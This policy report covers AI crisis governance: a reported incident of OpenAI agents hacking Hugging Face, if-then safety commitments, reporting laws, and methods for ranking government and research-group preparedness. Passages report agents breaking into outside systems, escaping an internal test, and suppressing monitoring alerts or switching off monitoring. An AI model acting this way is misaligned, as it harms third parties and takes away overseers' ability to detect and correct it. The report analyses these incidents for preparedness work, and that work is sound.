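The remedy for the three-month delay depends on its cause. If OpenAI first discovered the access when it searched millions of old test and training runs after July, it needed better monitoring. If someone had recognised the access earlier, the company needed a rule about whom to tell and how soon. Either way, Australian officials lost months in which they could have checked what the agent had read and whether anyone else had used the same route. Hugging Face noticed its own intruder, but a victim that doesn't has to rely on the developer to tell it.

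Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar cases there are. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but withheld the details from investigators. OpenAI had made 27 of these incidents public. Many of the others may have been trivial, and no court has tested the allegations. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had been transparent and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

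### If-then commitments

AI companies had made their own plans for dangerous models, often as if-then commitments. A company promises to put a specific safety measure in place if a model passes a capability threshold, and perhaps to pause until the measure is ready. The test result serves as the signpost and the threshold as the trigger. Companies that disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still make the same promise, because it requires little of them until a model passes the threshold. But the company itself usually sets the threshold, runs the test and judges whether its safeguards are good enough.

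Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

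OpenAI can reasonably claim to have kept this promise, since the Critical rating did lead to restrictions. But Astra was the first model to receive that rating. The model behind most of the July attack found previously unknown flaws and broke into another company's systems without having been rated Critical. It was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so safeguards that apply only at release would not cover it.

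OpenAI's longest pauses came after incidents more often than after test results. After the July incident, it suspended some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. After the escape on 20 September, it said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

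Anthropic had weakened its own commitment before these events, in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead. This is a serious argument, but the leading American companies have recently been within about two months of one another, so the exception could apply most of the time. In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports, which give outsiders more information about its plans but don't specify when it would have to stop.

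Yet Anthropic also paused some work after finding that its own models had broken into other organisations during tests. In August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies therefore stopped some work after an incident, though one had kept its framework and the other had dropped its pledge. Two companies over one summer are too little evidence to show that written commitments make no difference. The pauses were also partial and fairly short, whereas a pledge is hardest to keep when it requires a long pause while a rival catches up.

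### What governments have set up

Most official action in the United States has been investigation after the fact. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, which had actually escaped from an internal test. The mistake is small, but it shows how poorly officials can understand an incident.

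Reporting laws should help, but the current ones fit this case badly. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the July attack injured nobody. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. California's lawsuit relies instead on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

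Neither deadline would have sped up the disclosure of the July attack, since OpenAI told the public a day after finding the link. Both deadlines run from when a company recognises an incident, so they can't make up for slow detection. They could matter more for the incidents that OpenAI has not made public, if the law defined them clearly enough. A rule requiring developers to notify any organisation whose systems their agents had entered would have helped Australia more than a report to an office in California.

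Major AI companies also signed an agreement on responsible development with the White House in September. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes it as nonbinding. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. RAND's players had wanted such a channel in place before a crisis, so this is progress. The channel will still need named contacts and an agreed definition of an incident. It will also need regular test calls, because officials who have never used the line may hesitate to report something embarrassing on it.

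*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, had predicted in March that a crisis might make this kind of cooperation possible. It argues that better-designed summits will not produce binding rules because the United States and China are too committed to competing. A crisis could change that, but governments usually respond with institutions and networks they already have. The paper contrasts the response to the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, which Chatham House calls "networked", with the improvised response to Covid-19. It recommends draft treaties, direct contacts between experts, and government AI institutes with formal crisis powers and triggers for using them.

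The July response was networked too, but mainly among companies. OpenAI and Hugging Face could compare evidence because one was already a customer of the other, and OpenAI brought in a security firm and outside researchers within weeks. A company with no such contacts might have waited much longer for an answer. The political response partly supports Wilkinson and colleagues, since the channel with China came ten weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. However, the summit also covered trade, and the White House agreement is voluntary. Their case studies also can't show how often a crisis leads to lasting rules, because they omit crises after which governments did nothing.

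### How the exercises' findings held up

These events most clearly support the European officials who put agreed thresholds first on their list. OpenAI's staff saw the alarm on 27 June and investigated it correctly, but had no clear threshold at which they had to stop the test. The Medicare case and California's dispute over the 80 incidents also support the warning that governments depend on developers for information.

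The players in Robot Insurgency wanted a faster way to trace an attack. In July the companies identified the attacker by comparing what each already knew, so a trusted place to pool evidence may help as much as better forensic tools. The incident also casts some doubt on the advice to rely on developers for detection, because the victim disclosed the attack before the developer knew it was involved.

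One result from the games looks too pessimistic. No team in Intelligence Rising ever delayed its most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns, whereas OpenAI shelved a finished model. However, OpenAI had already released Astra, so it gave up less than a team would by stopping just before the end of the race.

The incident left much of what the exercises covered untested. Nobody had to shut down robots, restore a power grid or decide whether to retaliate against another country, and the telephones worked throughout. The agents were trying to pass a test and made no serious attempt to survive it. OpenAI's new procedures also depend on an alarm reaching a person. According to the Associated Press' account of California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off the monitoring itself. If an agent did that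 during an attack, the 30-minute period would not start.

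## A five-person team's method for ranking government crisis capabilities

Governments played almost no part in ending the July attack. The new state laws will send them incident reports, but these will only be useful if somebody can act on them. In a more serious attack, a government might have to disconnect a data centre, check a developer's claims or reach an ally within hours, and it can't prepare for everything. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose which capabilities to prioritise. The five-person team, working without direct funding in a programme at Arcadia Impact, wrote a varied set of AI crisis scenarios, rated how much each government capability would help in each one, and ranked the capabilities by applying simple rules to these ratings.

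### Planning for what a state must be able to do

In risk-based planning, a government ranks threats by likelihood and harm, then prepares for those at the top. Capability-based planning instead identifies what the government must be able to do across many different threats. The American response at the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 shows why this can work. An expert told Congress's auditors that the response combined five familiar routines, for a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and a crowd. Responders could have practised all of these without imagining the attack.

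The method comes from defence planning. Paul Davis of RAND defines it as planning under uncertainty for capabilities that suit a wide range of challenges, within an economic framework. The economic framework matters because almost any capability is useful in some crisis. The US Defense Department adopted the method in 2001, but Davis says the department often didn't make the choices its budget required at first.

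Mengesha and colleagues think the method suits AI because experts disagree widely about what will happen and when. They also point out that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out risks below a minimum likelihood and treats AI as a chronic pressure instead of a possible emergency. That makes the National Capabilities Assessment the only current way for British officials to prepare for a sudden AI crisis.

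### The American list of 2005

The Department of Homeland Security used the method after the 2001 attacks. It started from 15 National Planning Scenarios written by a White House council. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. According to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), the council left out emergencies for which the country already had well-tested responses, and those that would need only some of the capabilities that another scenario required. The omissions included floods and industrial accidents.

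Officials listed more than 1,600 tasks that the scenarios might require, picked out about 300 critical ones, and grouped these under 36 capabilities. The Department of Homeland Security's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) has 37, including search and rescue, laboratory testing and fatality management.

The 12 terrorism scenarios seem to have skewed this list at the expense of other threats, but less than Mengesha and colleagues suggest. GAO found that only six of the 36 capabilities were specific to terrorism, and the department estimated that about 80 percent of the tasks would be necessary in any of the scenarios. The skew is clearest in prevention, where every capability concerned terrorism. Although nobody can prevent a hurricane, regulators can prevent chemical spills, and scenarios that included an industrial accident might have led to a capability for that. Most of the grant money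 also went to terrorism, largely because Congress and the president had asked for it.

The department also had not ranked the scenarios on its list by risk, so GAO couldn't see how it would decide which gaps to pay to close first. The AI version has the same weakness.

In 2011 President Obama replaced the directive behind the list. The new policy put less emphasis on planning scenarios and used a different set of capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System*. But the *National Preparedness Goal* (2011) calls the new set an "evolution" of the old one, and the *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* matches each of the 37 old entries to a new one. State and local governments still have to assess themselves against the response capabilities every year to receive certain federal grants, according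 to GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*. Fifteen scenarios from the early 2000s may therefore still somewhat influence local spending. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on signposts for revising any AI scenarios they adopt.

### The scenario library

The AI library covers four classes of threat. For each class, the team chose three axes with two possible values.

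| Class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many actors have the AI capability | Harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or has not begun to improve itself repeatedly |
| Power concentration | Somebody intends the outcome or nobody does | The actor is or is not authorised to use AI this way | AI acts alone or a person approves the decisive step |
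| AI and biology | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised | Few or many actors |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or unintended | Few or many actors | AI acts alone or a person approves |

The attack on Hugging Face would be classified as an unintended cyberattack by AI acting alone, using a capability that few actors have. It was too small for the library because the team's three severity levels start at harm to a whole nation or system, followed by global catastrophe and a threat to human existence. When several published scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the most severe.

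Three axes with two values each give eight combinations, so four classes should give 32 scenarios. The full matrix has only 28, and a comparison with the British government's AI scenarios uses 29. Mengesha and colleagues don't explain either number. They may have dropped combinations that made no sense, as planners do in morphological analysis. If so, readers need to know which ones, since the main advantage of this sampling method is that everyone can see what the library includes.

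### Capabilities as pairs

The team describes each capability as a function and a target. "Contain × deployment", for example, means that a government can cut off an AI system that people are already using. Four targets (data, computing power, models and deployment) come from *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), and the team added seven more that a crisis response might have to act on. It took the functions from guides to incident response and proposals for AI emergencies. The team arrived at 65 capabilities.

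A pair is more specific than a goal like "improve AI security", but it doesn't set a standard of performance. American law defines a capability as the means to do a task under specific conditions and to a specific level of performance. "Contain × compute" could mean disconnecting one server by tomorrow or a hundred data centres within ten minutes. The raters decide what a pair means separately for each scenario, so a high total may combine several different capabilities, some much harder to build than others.

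### The five ratings

For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions and gives two scores.

| Rating | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? If not, the rater leaves the rest blank |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation? |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place? |
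| Effectiveness, 1 to 3 | From no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis |
| Side effects, 1 to 3 | From money and effort only to harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the danger |

Raters write down their reasons before they score. They also have to decide when the government would act, because an order to disconnect an AI system is much more useful on the first day than in the third week. The team uses the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target.

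Raters also assume, when judging a capability, that the earlier capabilities it depends on are missing and the later ones that depend on it are in place. For example, a rater scoring detection assumes that somebody can contain whatever is found, while a rater scoring containment can't count on good detection. This makes it easier to judge each capability separately, but it probably favours those that come early in a response, such as getting institutions to mobilise. Rescoring a few scenarios with the opposite assumption would show how much this affects the ranking.

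### The decision rules

A rule counts the scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions. The team compared five.

| Rule | A scenario counts if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | The capability applies, effectiveness is at least 2 and side effects are at most 2 |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness is 3 and side effects are at most 2 |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness is at least 2 and side effects are 1 |
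| Load-bearing | The capability is necessary and effectiveness is at least 2 |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

An invented example shows how two rules can disagree. Suppose a government is considering a legal power to make cloud companies disconnect computers.

In the first scenario, an AI system copies itself onto rented computers in three countries. Only the power would stop it quickly enough, though other customers would lose service for several days. In the second, criminals attack hospitals with an open-weight model running on their own machines, so an order to cloud companies would achieve almost nothing. In the third, a laboratory accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, and the power doesn't apply.

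The alternative is a standing crisis team that brings departments and companies together. It would help somewhat in all three scenarios but wouldn't be decisive in any, and it would require only money and staff time.

| Scenario | Disconnection power: effectiveness | Disconnection power: side effects | Crisis team: effectiveness | Crisis team: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI copies itself | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
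| Attacks on hospitals | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Escaped virus | – | – | 2 | 1 |
| **No-regret count** | **1 of 3** | | **3 of 3** | |
| **Decisive-only count** | **1 of 3** | | **0 of 3** | |

The crisis team ranks first under the no-regret rule, and the disconnection power ranks first under the decisive-only rule. A government that mainly wants to be of some use in any crisis would start with the team, while one that fears the first scenario most would start with the disconnection power.

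The cut-offs also affect the counts. If the rented computers also held hospital records, a rater might give the power's side effects a 3 in the first scenario. The power's count would then fall to zero under both rules, even though nothing else could stop the AI. It would still count under the load-bearing rule, which doesn't include side effects.

The no-regret rule counts the scenarios in which a capability does acceptably and ignores any severe harm in the rest, so it doesn't measure regret, despite its name. Similar counts in Robust Decision Making share this weakness. A government could still cause that harm, even though it can choose not to use a capability, because it may not know which crisis it is in, as the players in Robot Insurgency found.

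None of the five rules uses the deployable rating either. If officials could assemble the crisis team on the day but needed a new law for the disconnection power, preparing the law would be more urgent, even under the no-regret rule. Before ranking what to build, a planner should probably set aside anything the government could improvise.

### What the pilot found

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Rating every capability just once in every scenario would take 65 × 28 = 1,820 assessments, and the 13 account for 364 of them. Mengesha and colleagues call the results illustrative and say they don't hold strongly to the ranking.

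Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which containing deployed AI systems came first, meeting the conditions in 32 percent of scenarios, compared with 4 percent for mobilising institutions. Like the crisis team in the example, coordination was useful in almost all scenarios but rarely decided the outcome.

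The team suggests that if most rules keep producing similar rankings, a government could act before agreeing on how much risk to accept. That would be valuable, but some of the agreement comes from the method itself. Any scenario that counts under the do-no-harm rule also counts under the no-regret rule, and any that counts under the worst-case rule also counts under the load-bearing rule. All five rules also use the same people's ratings. The one rule that required a decisive effect changed the order, so a government still has to decide whether partial help is good enough.

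In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government that lacked any one of them would fail. If each of the 12 independently has a 90 percent chance of working when needed, the chance that all 12 work is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent. In such a crisis, buying capabilities one at a time from the top of a list may achieve very little until the set is complete, which casts some doubt on ranking them individually at all.

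It may also be too pessimistic. Raters had to judge whether anything could replace a capability that no state has ever used, and they could easily have overlooked a substitute. The number of indispensable capabilities varied as much within each class of threat as between classes. One power-concentration scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", had none. Mengesha and colleagues think either their list is missing something or an emergency response is the wrong way to address the problem.

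All but one of the 13 capabilities would usually need preparation. The gap between what scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for power concentration. It was smaller for biology (38 percent) and cyberattacks (36 percent), where existing institutions could handle more of the response. The biology figure may be too low, given how slowly Britain's existing institutions set up Covid-19 testing.

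Mengesha and colleagues also looked for capabilities that existential scenarios required and global catastrophes did not. They found four, all forms of containment, aimed at computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure. Developing these four could be a practical way to prepare for the worst cases. But the earlier result was that 32 percent of the 28 scenarios, or about nine, needed containment, and the team classed only seven as existential. At least some lesser crises probably need containment too. The team had not yet rated the severity of the cyber scenarios, which may account for the difference.

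### Raters, weights, costs and timing

The five team members chose the axes, collected the scenarios, listed the capabilities and scored them. They would like a large panel of experts to take over the scoring, with some people arguing each case and others turning the arguments into scores. They also tried using language models as raters, but say that someone must first check those ratings against expert judgement. A simpler first step would be for a second team to score the same 20 or 30 cases without seeing the first team's answers. If the two teams disagreed about which capabilities were necessary, adding more scenarios wouldn't help much.

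As in the Colorado River study, the choice of scenarios implicitly weights the results. Suppose each of the four classes has seven scenarios, and one capability helps in every biological scenario but in no others. It scores 7 ÷ 28 = 25 percent. If the team adds seven more biological scenarios, it scores 14 ÷ 35 = 40 percent, even though the world is no more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this but prefer not to add explicit weights, because doing so would bring back the predictions they want to avoid.

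The hidden weights favour extreme futures. The team preferred severe scenarios, and its library fits the British government's Take-Off future much better than Slow Burn. Every scenario could occur in at least two of the five British futures, though sometimes only in a weaker form. A minister who expects slow progress could reasonably distrust the ranking. The team could answer her by showing how the ranking changes when some scenarios are given more weight. It has already calculated separate rankings for each class of threat.

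The ratings ignore what each capability would cost to build. Suppose one would cost £400 million and help in 20 scenarios, while another would cost £20 million and help in 15. The rules would rank the first higher, but most treasuries would start with the second. Mengesha and colleagues say that their coarse scores can be used to rank capabilities but not to allocate money between them. The method leaves out the economic framework in Davis's definition, the same step that caused difficulty at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Adding even three rough cost bands would make the list more useful.

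The team also deliberately left out triggers, so the method doesn't show when to invest. Physical switches for shutting down robots may be a poor use of money while there are few robots, but a good one ten years later. A government could keep such a capability on the list and choose a signpost, such as the number of robots in public places, for deciding when to start. It would also have to audit what it can already do, because the team assumed a generally competent state, not any particular one, when rating capabilities.

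Two of the team's recommendations don't depend much on the exact ranking. Governments should name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and check their working contacts with developers, cloud companies and foreign regulators. Both are cheap, and players in the table-top exercises asked for similar things. This support is only partly independent, because the team drew some of its functions from earlier proposals with similar recommendations. In Britain, the Cabinet Office led the 2026 capabilities assessment, but Mengesha and colleagues found that no body was responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments.

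## How a small research group can choose a strategy with these methods

Mengesha's team ranked what governments should prepare. Small research groups that work on catastrophic AI risk must similarly decide how to use their own time, because three or four people can run only one or two projects a year and don't know which future they are preparing for. Several organisations have proposed using scenarios to choose projects, and some have used them this way.

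### A one-month pilot

Marie Davidsen Buhl of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, proposed a team to study how organisations concerned with existential risk from AI should prepare now for changes over roughly the next five years. Such analysis would help the whole field a little, but it probably wouldn't help any single organisation enough to justify doing the work itself. The team would describe an important scenario, work out the best response, ask organisations how they would really respond, and look for gaps that recur across scenarios. It would also run simple crisis exercises, partly to build trust between leaders of different organisations.

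Her example scenarios include a "warning shot" that suddenly changes what is politically possible, strong evidence that human-level AI will arrive within a year, and a war between the United States and China.

Buhl suggested starting with a pilot in which two people spend a month on a report about one scenario, costing about $16,000 in salaries. They would judge the report by their own impressions and by feedback from the people it was meant to help. The pilot is cheap, but this test is weak, as the favourable feedback on Exercise Cygnus showed. The pair could instead ask a few organisations to write down their plans beforehand, then check whether the report changed any of them. They would also need at least one more scenario to find out whether a response that suits the first fails in another.

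Buhl was only moderately enthusiastic about the idea and gave four arguments against it. People who could do this well might achieve more by working directly on AI policy. Others had already thought hard about strategy, so new insights might be scarce. Experts and leaders might not give the project their time. And the team could leak sensitive information, give bad advice or distract people from more important work. She had spent about 20 hours on the proposal and reported no pilot in her post.

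She also considered several alternatives. One was a reserve of people who could be called up in a crisis, but an earlier project of this kind, ALERT, never started despite a search for a founder in 2022. Another was to urge governments to plan for AI crises, which she set aside partly because they might not yet have enough ways to influence such a crisis. That approach has since progressed furthest, through RAND's exercises and the work of Mengesha's team.

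### Parameters, threat models and theories of victory

Convergence Analysis, a think tank that studies existential risk from AI, builds scenarios from strategic parameters, the features of the world that determine which strategies would work. These include how much time is left before AI transforms society and how hard it is to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. A parameter can be fixed for one actor but a choice for another. Congress can change American export policy, for example, but a small charity has to take it as given.

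To judge a strategy within a scenario, the group's researchers use threat models, which describe paths to an existential catastrophe, and theories of victory, which describe paths to avoiding one. They think theories of victory may be more useful, because it is easier to aim for one outcome than to avoid many. A good theory of victory should also keep reducing the risk over time. If a strategy only holds the risk at 1 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

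Convergence Analysis says that people can reason through every combination of at most about four to six parameters. In a study of EU competition law, Hua and Belfield chose five parameters with 486 combinations and had to examine most of the parameters separately, which can miss effects that appear only in combination. For example, someone who would generally prefer advanced AI to take 20 years instead of five might prefer it sooner if making it safe turned out to be easy. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and more than 15 million combinations. They reduced these to four scenarios by finding clusters in experts' forecasts, so the scenarios are only as reliable as those forecasts.

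Unlike Buhl's pilot, this programme has a track record. According to Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, nine people with a budget of $950,000 produced more than 170 pages of scenario research in 2024, alongside other work. They set up a network of more than 30 scenario researchers and held a conference where 25 experts worked through three scenarios for AI and the economy. In December, the group also published a comparison of three global strategies (cooperative development, a strategic advantage for one side and a worldwide moratorium) under different assumptions about timing and technical difficulty.

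The clearest policy effects that Convergence Analysis reports came from work more conventional than its scenarios. Its study of registers for AI models informed a proposed American reporting rule, and some of its wording went into the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This is the group's own account, but it also had a strong reason to claim similar successes for its scenarios, because in March 2025 it had only enough money to last until June.

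### Four responses to advanced AI

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sorts about 400 research questions by four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work on technical governance at MIRI, and the paper's risk ratings are their own.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
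| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The American government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies make most of the decisions | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries deter each other from building advanced AI by threatening to sabotage it | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

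Harmful lock-in means the world gets stuck with bad values or rulers, for example under a stable global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher conclude that only the first scenario has acceptable risk.

The ratings mostly follow from the descriptions, so the low figures for a halt apply to a world in which countries have already agreed on one and can enforce it. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of reaching that point as a drawback, but it doesn't affect the ratings. A government that tried for a halt and failed could end up in a situation described in one of the other rows.

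A small group can't choose between these responses, so it can treat them as futures in which its work might or might not be useful. The list of questions is more helpful here than the ratings, because Barnett and Scher mark the scenarios in which answering each of the most important questions would help. For example, designing an emergency response plan helps in all four scenarios, while working out how an American national project would notice that its strategy was too dangerous helps in only one.

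The analysis has clearly guided the team's own work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, drafts an agreement that would halt dangerous advances but keep current, safe uses of AI. The analysis's influence on governments is harder to see. In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI reached the same conclusion as before and described the world of April 2026 as similar to Light-Touch.

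### The decision and the uncertainties

A group that wants to choose its own strategy should start with a decision it can actually make, and with a budget and a deadline. Suppose three researchers have £300,000 and must decide by January what to work on for the next year. They have three options:

- **Reporting rules:** draft laws that would make AI companies report dangerous incidents.
- **Emergency plan:** work out with officials and cloud companies who would disconnect an AI system that had escaped control.
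- **Verification research:** develop ways for countries to check that nobody's data centres are training banned AI systems.

The group then lists uncertainties and asks, for each one, whether knowing the answer would change its choice. If not, the group can leave that uncertainty out, even if it is interesting.

CFG followed a longer version of this process for its AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team started with 25 parameters that could affect important decisions and kept nine. It dropped those that mainly acted through others, such as a public backlash, and those that mainly followed from others, such as job losses. It defined each of the nine as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI could make AI research at least three times as fast. That gave 2⁹ = 512 combinations, which the team reduced by ruling out certain pairs and triplets of outcomes and grouping the remaining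 combinations.

CFG thought futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse were plausible, but left them out because misuse mattered more to policymakers. A group that used the same filter would overrate projects to counter misuse. CFG also defined a "narrow" American lead over China as less than a year in one place and at least a year in another. An inconsistency like this could make a group reject the wrong futures, so it helps to have an outsider read the definitions first.

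The three researchers choose two uncertainties: how fast AI advances, and whether the United States and China cooperate on its risks. Combining these in a two-by-two grid gives four scenarios: Slow Rivalry, Slow Accord, Fast Accord and Fast Rivalry. Each needs a page describing how it comes about. With more time, the researchers could add one or two scenarios that don't fit the grid, such as a future in which one company gets years ahead of everyone else.

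### Rating the projects

Each researcher rates every project from 0 to 10 in each scenario. They write down their ratings and reasons alone before the group compares them, so that the most senior person doesn't decide every rating. A rating should measure how much harm the project would prevent, not how smoothly it would go. Otherwise a project that succeeds in a fairly safe world gets the same rating as one that succeeds in a dangerous world. The ratings below are invented.

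| Option | Slow Rivalry | Slow Accord | Fast Accord | Fast Rivalry | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | 6 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Emergency plan | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Verification research | 3 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Equal split | 3.67 | 6 | 5.33 | 4.67 | 3.33 |

Reporting rules do best when legislators have time to pass them. The emergency plan matters most when AI advances quickly and nobody has agreed to slow down. Verification research is useful only if countries want to check on each other, so it does badly in Fast Rivalry, scoring 6 points lower than the emergency plan.

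If each project delivers a third of its benefit for a third of the budget, an equal split scores the average of the three projects in every scenario. It is never the best option, but its largest regret, in Fast Rivalry, is only 3.33.

### Testing the ratings

Next, the researchers change the ratings one at a time to see which affect the choice. They gave verification research a 2 in Fast Rivalry because they assumed nobody would use it without a treaty. But a government might use the same methods at home to find out what companies were training. If that raised the rating to 5, the project's largest regret would fall from 6 to 3, and it would become the best single project. Any rating above 3 would put it ahead.

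No other three-point increase in the table brings any project's largest regret below 4, so the researchers should check this rating first. They could ask several officials whether they would use such methods without a treaty, and what they would need. They should also check the emergency plan's 8 in Fast Rivalry, because the regret of verification research there depends on the gap between the two projects' ratings. Cutting the 8 to 5 would have the same effect on that regret as the three-point increase.

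The same rating affects which option ranks first if the researchers treat all four scenarios as equally likely. Reporting rules then have the highest average, 5.25, and verification research averages 5. Raising the uncertain rating to 5 lifts verification research to 5.75, which puts it first.

Even with the higher rating, the equal split's largest regret is 2.67, which is smaller than that of any single project. But this assumes that benefits scale with the budget. Suppose each project costs £60,000 in recruitment and introductions before it produces anything. A single project then has £240,000 left. If the researchers run all three, each project has £40,000 left and achieves only a sixth of its full benefit. With the original ratings, the split's largest regret rises to 5.67, which is higher than that of reporting rules or the emergency plan alone. The three-way split loses its advantage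 once the fixed cost passes about £45,000 per project.

A two-way split may still work. If the researchers divide the money between the emergency plan and verification research, each project has £90,000 after fixed costs, and the largest regret is 4.25, lower than for any single project under the original ratings. But if they learn that the uncertain rating should be 5, verification research alone is better, with a largest regret of 3. With these fixed costs, the researchers could therefore use a few interviews to decide whether to run one project or two.

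### Signposts, a rehearsal and predictions

The group should also choose signposts, which are events that would lead it to revise its strategy. CFG's definitions are precise enough to serve as some of these. One is a binding agreement between at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, to restrict the most dangerous AI development. But others would probably already be working on verification by the time such an agreement was reached, so the group might choose an earlier signpost, such as the two main powers starting formal talks on inspections. It might also keep some money unspent so that it could respond.

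Convergence Analysis points out that researchers can also use scenarios to find questions worth forecasting. In the example, the emergency plan has the highest expected value if the probability of Fast Rivalry is above about 37 percent and the other three scenarios are equally likely. The researchers could therefore ask forecasters about early signs of Fast Rivalry.

The group should also rehearse one crisis, preferably one in which its members would have to act. For example, an employee of an AI company calls on a Friday evening to say that a model has copied itself outside the company's control. The researchers have to decide whom to tell, how to protect the caller and who will speak to journalists. The exercise takes an afternoon if someone who isn't playing writes the events. The researchers may find that nobody has a telephone number for the right official, which they can fix soon afterwards.

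Finally, they write down dated predictions with probabilities, both about the world and about their own work. For example, they might give a 60 percent chance that a government body will ask for a briefing on their research by the end of the year. The record makes it harder to claim afterwards that they had expected the outcome. They should also write down which project they would have chosen without the exercise. If the exercise never changes their choice, they can stop doing it.

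### Language models as writers, experts and players

A language model can draft a scenario in minutes, but Abdelwahed and colleagues warn that such stories are often inconsistent even when they read smoothly. It is probably safer to use a model to critique a draft than to write one. The group can ask it which events in their draft contradict each other, or what each party would do next, and then check the answers themselves.

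AI models can also simulate a panel of experts. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) used one model to simulate five experts discussing Germany's energy system up to 2050. The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three possible states each, then scored how each state of a factor would help or hinder each state of the other factors. That takes 15 × 14 × 3 × 3 = 1,890 scores, far more than most human panels have time for. A program used the scores to simulate 10,000 possible pathways, and ten simulated stakeholders chose one of them.

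The method leaves a complete transcript, which real workshops rarely do. But Ross and Ross present it as a proof of concept and did not compare the panel with real experts. They instructed the model to make its experts argue, yet a single model played all the parts, so any fact it lacked would be missing from every side of the argument. They also instructed the stakeholders to prefer pathways that reached net-zero emissions by 2050. The stakeholders' choice of such a pathway is therefore weak evidence of what German industry or voters would accept.

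*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as the crowd in an emergency exercise. Five emergency planners at an American university used a simulation of a graduation ceremony with 12,278 attendees, each controlled by a language model. The planners could move police, close exits or reword an announcement, then watch how the crowd reacted and ask individual attendees why they had moved.

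During a simulated shooting, one planner saw people with limited mobility crossing the whole stadium because only one exit was accessible to them. The team had not raised this problem in its earlier tabletop exercises. The planners also found faults in the simulation, where attendees stopped to agree with their friends before fleeing, stood in orderly groups, and gave answers that were too similar.

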